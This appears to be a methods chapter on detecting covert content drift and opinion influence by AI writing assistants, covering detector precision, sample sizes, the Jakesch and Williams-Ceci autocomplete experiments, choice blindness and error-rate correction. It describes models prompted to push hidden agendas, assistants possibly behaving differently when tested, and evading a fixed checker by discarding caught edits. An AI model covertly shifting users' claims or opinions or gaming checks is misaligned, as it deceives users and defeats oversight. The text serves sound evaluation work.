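The tips looked like advertising, so people noticed them. A hidden version would combine abilities that researchers have demonstrated separately. Some models can imitate a person's style well enough to get past certain checkers, and Tsirtsis and colleagues changed the political tilt of a model's edits by changing its system prompt. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) used prompts to make two small, unmodified models give answers with covert agendas, such as promoting a product or a political view. Researchers have not observed a company secretly changing its users' claims while keeping their style, but it remains possible.

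Srivastav and colleagues also tested how well LLM judges could find the agendas. When the prompt described the type of manipulation, OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of cases, but without that description it missed 52%. GPT-5.4 did better without a description, missing 27% and wrongly flagging 10% of harmless answers. Even so, most of its warnings would be false if manipulation were rare. The share of flagged texts that are truly manipulated is:

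precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Here π is the share of all texts that are manipulated, TPR is the share of those that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless texts that it flags. If 100 of 10,000 texts were manipulated, GPT-5.4 would catch 73 but also flag 990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. These tests used chatbot answers with fairly obvious manipulation. Hidden changes in edited text might be harder to spot, though having the source draft, which these judges lacked, would help an evaluator.

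Anyone who can run a fixed checker in advance can discard the edits it catches and use the ones it misses. Suppose a checker catches 90% of biased edits and someone generates ten biased versions of a text. If the checker's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one version will pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The person doesn't need to know why it passed. Random codes that inflate a contribution score exploit a fixed measure in much the same way.

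Several precautions make this harder:

- **Held-out checks.** The evaluator keeps some tests and test texts secret, and changes them from time to time. The people who configure the assistant shouldn't choose them or see the detailed results.
- **Unlike measures.** Two LLM judges may share a blind spot. Kaliutau, for example, found that all four judges missed planted changes more often inside a broader rewrite. A search for lost hedges, a count of dropped claims by side and a question to readers are likely to fail on different texts.
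- **Human review of random samples.** If 1% of texts contain a changed claim, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The assistant can't avoid the sample if nobody knows in advance which texts it will contain, but the reviewers still have to recognise the change.
- **Tests on aggregates.** An assistant can keep every edit small enough to excuse, but if the edits favour one side, their average will eventually show it.

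Srivastav and colleagues also recommend combining several safeguards, including monitoring during use and audits of many interactions, instead of relying on one detector.

### How many texts it takes to reveal a small tilt

Suppose an assistant moves texts towards one side by an average of 0.02 on a stance scale from 0 to 1. The change varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.15, partly because the scores are noisy. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the tilt (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The approximate number of texts needed is:

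n = ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the tilt. For a two-sided test, which looks for a tilt in either direction, z₁ is 1.96 for the 5% false alarm rate and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives:

n = (2.80 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21² = 441

A writer who examined only their own letter would have almost no chance of detecting such a tilt. The same test on a single edit would raise an alarm about 5.2% of the time with the tilt and 5% of the time without it.

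A provider with logs of 10,000 suitable edits could detect the tilt easily. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, would be 0.15 / √10,000, or 0.0015, so a tilt of 0.02 would be about 13 standard errors from zero. Outsiders rarely have such logs, but they could submit 441 drafts. The drafts would have to look ordinary, because the assistant might otherwise behave differently during the test.

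All 441 texts have to be different, because repeated edits of one letter aren't independent. Halving the tilt to 0.01 quadruples the number of texts needed to 1,764. Comparing the assistant's edits with another editor's edits of different texts requires 882 texts per group at the original tilt of 0.02, assuming that both groups vary equally.

An average over all topics can hide a tilt on one of them. If the assistant moves texts by 0.20, but only on a topic that accounts for 1% of its work, the average shift is 0.002, and detecting it would take about 44,100 texts. Testing that topic separately would take far fewer. But an evaluator who tests 100 topics at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the assistant has no tilt, so they should confirm any finding on new texts.

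The stance score must also be able to detect the kind of change in question. It might miss the misleading order of events in the bakery example, and then scoring more texts wouldn't help. An evaluator could instead ask readers of each version how likely it is that the lane caused the bakery to close, and average the difference between the two groups' answers over many such texts.

Even a clear tilt doesn't show that anyone intended it, because a deliberate instruction and an unintended tendency in the model can produce the same average tilt. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the system prompt, the training records or the company's internal messages.

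## Designing a study of an assistant's influence on content

The tilt tests in the previous sections start from drafts that people finished before the assistant saw them, but autocomplete leaves no such draft. Suppose the bus rider types "I think the city should", and the assistant offers "build a permanent bus lane on Mill Street". The rider ignores the suggestion but then asks for a permanent lane in their own words. Without the suggestion, the rider might have asked for a one-year trial. Comparing drafts can't reveal any such influence because there is only one version, and measuring reused wording would reveal almost nothing.

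An experiment can estimate what a group of riders would have written without the assistant, which no log can show for any one rider. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the letters from riders without it show what the others would have written on average. The main analysis should keep people who ignored the assistant in the group that got it, because sorting people by use would undo the random assignment, as it did in the essay study on money and happiness.

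In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the stage before drafting. They asked 60 people to list reasons supporting a claim about health. Half were randomly assigned to a group that could use GPT-4 from the start, and the rest had to save at least three ideas of their own first. The early users' ideas were more similar to the model's suggestions, with an average score of 0.90 compared with 0.65 for the other group, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations (d = 0.75).

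Some of this gap follows from the design, since nobody can copy a suggestion they haven't seen. The score also rises with the number of suggestions a person requested. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each suggestion scores 0.6 if there were four suggestions and 0.9 if there were nine. Early users may have requested more. The procedure is still worth reusing, because the three saved ideas record what each person thought before the model contributed anything.

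### An assistant set to argue one side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment on whether an assistant changes its users' opinions as well as their texts. In the experiment, 1,506 people in the United States replied to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned 507 of them to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant set to argue that social media is good, and 491 to write with one set to argue that it is bad. The assistant ran on GPT-3 and offered to continue the text whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second. Writers could accept its words one at a time.

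The team gave the model a hidden instruction specifying which side to take. In early trials the model still followed writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the team inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, so it may go along with its user more often than this one did.

A separate group of 500 judges labelled the sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Each assistant shifted the average post by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

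The writers then took a survey, with other questions placed before the main one to make its purpose less obvious. Among those who used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Opinions moved less than half as far as the texts did. This suggests that some posts overstated how far their writers agreed with the assistant, although survey answers and sentence labels aren't strictly comparable.

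Haste explains part of the effect on the posts. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but those who took four to six minutes still showed a clear shift (d = 0.34). Most people didn't copy the suggestions wholesale. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions after the task rather than before it, in case stating a view made people stick to it. The assistants had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so results that divide people by their earlier opinion are less secure than the main ones. For example, 10% of those whose view matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed, but some people may be in the wrong group.

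The experiment covered one session and one topic, which the team picked partly because few people have entrenched views on it. It shows what a strongly biased assistant can do, but provides little evidence of how biased ordinary assistants are.

### Suggestions compared with a list of arguments

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, filled several of these gaps in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The follow-up's two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

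In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and some had autocomplete from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. Others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than those of people who wrote alone. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list, so reading new arguments doesn't seem to fully explain the shift. But people read the list before writing and saw the suggestions while writing, so the difference could be due to timing as well as to writing with the tool.

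About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. These people selected themselves, so they may have differed from the comparison group from the start, despite random assignment. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the 30% probably started out further from the AI's position, which makes it harder to attribute their shift towards it to self-selection. A measure of copied text would have missed this shift because these people accepted no suggested text.

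The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote, which reduces the risk that stating a view would affect the essay. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while other participants' opinions did not. The team warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

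Both experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shift may fade. They also don't establish its cause. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, or the suggested arguments may just have been easier to recall.

### Choosing the groups

Which groups a new study needs depends on what its designers want to learn. In a study of the Mill Street bus lane, they might make these comparisons:

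| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Assistant set to favour the lane, and the same assistant set to oppose it | The effect of which side the suggestions take |
| Ordinary assistant, and no assistant | The effect of the product as people really use it |
| Live suggestions, and a list of the same arguments | The effect of writing with suggestions, beyond that of reading them |

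Only the middle comparison can show whether a real product shifts opinion. The top comparison is the best-controlled test of whether a biased product would do so, because both groups have the same tool and the same interruptions.

Detecting an effect on writers' opinions takes a much larger sample than detecting an effect on their texts. With 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, detecting an effect of size d takes about 2 × (2.80 / d)² people per group. An effect on texts of d = 0.5 therefore takes 63 people per group, while an effect on opinions of d = 0.2 takes 392. A study with 63 people per group could easily detect the assistant's effect on the essays but miss its effect on the writers' opinions.

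The study should also measure the letters and the opinions separately, because the letters misrepresent their writers only if the opinions haven't shifted too.

### Crossing style with content

Once a study has before-and-after texts, its designers will probably want an automatic detector of changed content, which needs a test of its own. A good test varies style and content independently, so that every source text has four versions. Here they are for the bus rider's "I think the city should try a bus lane on Mill Street for a year":

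| | Content kept | Content changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Style kept** | I think the city should try out a bus lane on Mill Street for a year. | I think the city should put a bus lane on Mill Street for good. |
| **Style changed** | In my opinion, the municipality ought to introduce a bus lane on Mill Street for a trial period of one year. | In my opinion, the municipality ought to introduce a permanent bus lane on Mill Street. |

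Each combination exposes a different error. The invented figures below show how often two detectors report a change in content. One is reasonable but imperfect, and the other responds only to style.

| Style | Content | Imperfect detector | Style-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 4% | 0% |
| Changed | Kept | 20% | 100% |
| Kept | Changed | 92% | 0% |
| Changed | Changed | 70% | 100% |

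When nothing of substance has changed, the detector's false alarms come from noise, such as an extractor listing different claims on different runs. The faithful paraphrases show how many more false alarms rewording causes. Planting an edit in otherwise familiar prose tests whether the detector can find a changed claim that still sounds like the writer. Planting the same edit in a full rewrite tests whether rewording hides it, as it did from the LLM judges in Kaliutau's planted-edit audit.

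Suppose a benchmark contains only the top and bottom rows, so that style and content always change together. The style-only detector gets everything right, although on all four rows it is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. This benchmark can't be used to distinguish a detector of changed claims from a detector of changed style, however many texts it contains. Liu and colleagues' classifier failed in the same way when the passage gave away the translation. With the opposite pairing, where every changed claim is a one-word edit and every faithful version is a thorough paraphrase, a program that flags nearly identical texts will also get a perfect score.

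Averages over the table can also hide the effect of style. Restyling raises the imperfect detector's false alarm rate from 4% to 20% and its miss rate from 8% to 30%. These changes nearly cancel in the overall alarm rate, which is 45% for restyled texts and 48% for the others. A study should report the false alarm and miss rates separately for restyled texts and the others.

TwiceTold and IdeaShift apply a similar principle to idea provenance by separating who supplied the ideas from who wrote the prose. For content drift, the following steps produce a usable set of texts:

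1. Collect source texts on several topics from many writers, and make all four versions of each one. Differences between the sources then affect every combination equally.
2. Plant known changes of several types, such as "may" to "will", a lost time limit, a missing source for a claim, a reversed reason and an invented fact.
3. Have people check every version for accidental changes.
4. Check that the restyled versions with changed content are no further from the source in style than the restyled versions without it. Otherwise style will still give the answer away.
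5. Add revisions that people made without AI, and have annotators label the changes in content. If the detector raises more alarms for AI revisions than for human ones with the same kinds of changes, it is partly detecting AI prose.
6. Add real edits by the assistant, which may be harder to judge than planted ones.

The number of writers matters more than the number of texts. If 20 people supply five texts each, and results for the same writer have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 texts provide about as much information as 56 independent ones (100 / (1 + 4 × 0.2)). The designers should also keep some writers and topics out of the data they use to adjust the detector, because a detector that has learned one columnist's habits may fail on another columnist.

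### Establishing what the writer meant

Unlike planted edits, real edits don't come with a correct answer, so a study of them needs evidence of what the writer meant before the assistant got involved. To collect this evidence, Röttger and colleagues had writers rate their agreement with a political proposal, list their reasons and write a paragraph of their own before seeing any AI text.

An agreement rating alone would miss the change in the bus letter, since someone who wants a trial and someone who wants a permanent lane might both choose 80 out of 100. The questions should cover the details that an assistant could change, including how long a measure should last, at whose expense, and how certain the writer is. Asking people these questions before they write might itself make them more consistent. To test this, the designers can question a random half of the participants beforehand and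 check whether the assistant has less effect on them.

Annotators then compare the source draft with the assisted version. They shouldn't know which is which, who did the editing or the study's hypothesis, and the order of the two texts should be randomised. This blinding will be imperfect because AI prose is often recognisable. Researchers can check how well the blinding worked by asking annotators afterwards to guess which text was assisted.

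Jakesch and colleagues' judges agreed on 84.1% of the sentences that more than one of them labelled. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Their kappa was 0.76, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 34% of sentences. Correcting for chance matters much more when changes are rare. Two annotators who each mark a random 5% of edits as drift will agree 90.5% of the time, mostly because both leave the same edits unmarked, yet their kappa will be zero. Researchers should report kappa or a similar measure for each type of change, and keep every annotator's labels instead of only the majority's.

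Some annotators should also read whole texts and state the conclusion of each, because labels for single sentences, like those in the social media study, don't show which side a post took.

### Asking writers whether they endorse a change

Annotators can determine that a claim changed, but only the writer knows whether the new claim is acceptable. Asking writers to judge the whole text is a poor way to find out. Röttger and colleagues told writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and the writers left 77% of the paragraphs unchanged. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. Yet the AI's version made their political views seem more extreme to readers, which most writers did not want. Warning writers about this did not change how often they edited or which version they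 preferred.

The writers may have been right, since someone who struggles to put an opinion into words could find that an AI's paragraph comes closer to it than their own. But people can also fail to notice that a statement isn't theirs, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) found that people noticed no more than 22% of altered answers to political questions during a Swedish election campaign.

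The effect extends to judgments about AI text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the other one and asked them to justify it as their own choice. They failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps. The responses were unfamiliar, so writers would probably be better at noticing changes to their own claims. The page also showed only one response, so people had nothing to compare it with.

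People can miss a change without accepting it. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's political answers in Argentina. Participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they didn't notice the alteration, and their voting intentions didn't change.

These findings suggest that the claim-by-claim review should show the writer both versions of each changed claim, in random order and without labels. The writer should say which version they meant, or both, or neither, and how confident they are. The list should also include a few decoys, claims that neither version contained. If writers endorse 30% of the decoys, their endorsement of the assistant's claims is weak evidence that they meant them.

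Even a careful endorsement may result from the assistant's influence. A rider who wanted a trial last month may now sincerely want a permanent lane because the assistant kept suggesting one. Asking the rider again a few weeks later shows whether the new opinion lasts, but not where it came from.

The control group can help researchers estimate the assistant's average effect. Suppose 60% of the people who used the assistant endorse the permanent lane, compared with 45% of those who wrote alone and first saw the claim in the questionnaire. The assistant then seems to have raised endorsement by 15 percentage points. Researchers can't tell which individuals it swayed, because most of the people who endorse the lane would have done so anyway.

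### When half the alerts are false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of edits that drift and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. If 5% of an assistant's edits drift, 2,000 edits include 100 with drift and 1,900 without. The detector catches 90 edits with drift but also flags 95 without it, so 90 of its 185 alerts, or about 49%, are correct.

On a typical benchmark, the same detector would look excellent, with 95% of its alerts correct if half the test texts contain drift. Both figures are accurate, but the 49% describes what a reviewer would experience. Reducing misses wouldn't help much, since even a detector that caught all 100 texts with drift would be right in only 51% of its alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% instead would raise the share of correct alerts from 49% to 83%.

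A detector that is too unreliable to judge one letter can still estimate how often an assistant changes claims. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

corrected rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of drifting edits that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of other edits that it does not flag. In the example, the detector flags 9.25% of all edits. The corrected rate is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%, which is the true rate.

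The evaluator has to estimate the two error rates from edits that people have labelled, so these rates are uncertain too. Suppose the evaluator used 100 edits with drift and 100 without. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 9% for the corrected rate, so the study can't rule out that the assistant never changes a claim. Labelling 1,000 edits without drift instead of 100 narrows the interval to between about 3% and 7%. When drift is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so most of the labelling effort should go into edits without drift.

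If 5% of edits contain drift, finding 100 real cases means reading about 2,000 edits, so evaluators will be tempted to measure the detector's sensitivity on planted changes instead. That may overstate its sensitivity. If the detector catches 90% of planted changes but only 70% of real ones, the corrected rate in the example should be 6.5%, not 5%.

Comparing two assistants is riskier because a judge's error rates can depend on whose output it is judging, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can reverse their order,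 and Fiedler found a case in which the wrong order looked statistically secure.

A drift detector's error rates could easily differ between assistants, because some assistants rewrite more heavily than others. Suppose assistant A makes light edits, and 5% of its texts drift. Assistant B rewrites everything but changes a claim in only 3% of texts. The detector catches 90% of the drift in both, but its false alarm rate is 5% for A and 12% for B, so it flags 14.3% of B's texts. If the evaluator corrects that figure using A's error rates, B's estimated drift rate is 11%, more than twice A's, although its true rate is lower. The evaluator should measure the error rates separately for each assistant.

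### What a report should state

A report should first state what kind of influence it studied, because "the AI changed the text" could mean that the assistant altered claims, made changes the writer didn't request, added someone else's ideas or influenced the writer's opinions. It should also say what evidence the evaluator had, including whether they saw the user's instruction. It needs a baseline, such as faithful paraphrases, human revisions or a control group, to show what results the same measurement produces when the assistant isn't responsible for a change.

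An overall error rate depends on the mix of changes in the test. A detector might catch 98% of reversed claims and 82% of lost time limits. Its sensitivity is 90% if the test contains equal numbers of each, but about 84% if nine-tenths of an assistant's changes are lost time limits. The report should therefore list errors by type of change, and give separate figures for texts with the original style and for rewritten ones. Any estimate needs a confidence interval that reflects both sampling error and uncertainty in the detector's error rates.

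For an invented study of one assistant, a summary that meets these requirements might read:

The study estimates how often the assistant changed a claim when users asked only for corrections to spelling and grammar. The detector received both drafts and the instruction, but no record of whether users noticed the changes. It flagged 185 of 2,000 edits. In a separate test on the same assistant's edits, it caught 49 of 50 planted reversals and 41 of 50 planted losses of a time limit, and wrongly flagged 50 of 1,000 edits that annotators had found harmless. Corrected for these errors, the estimated rate is 5% (95% confidence interval, 3% to 7%). For human proofreaders working on the same drafts, with the detector's error rates measured on their edits, it is 1% (0 to 3%). The detector may miss a larger share of real changes than of planted ones, in which case the assistant's true rate is higher.
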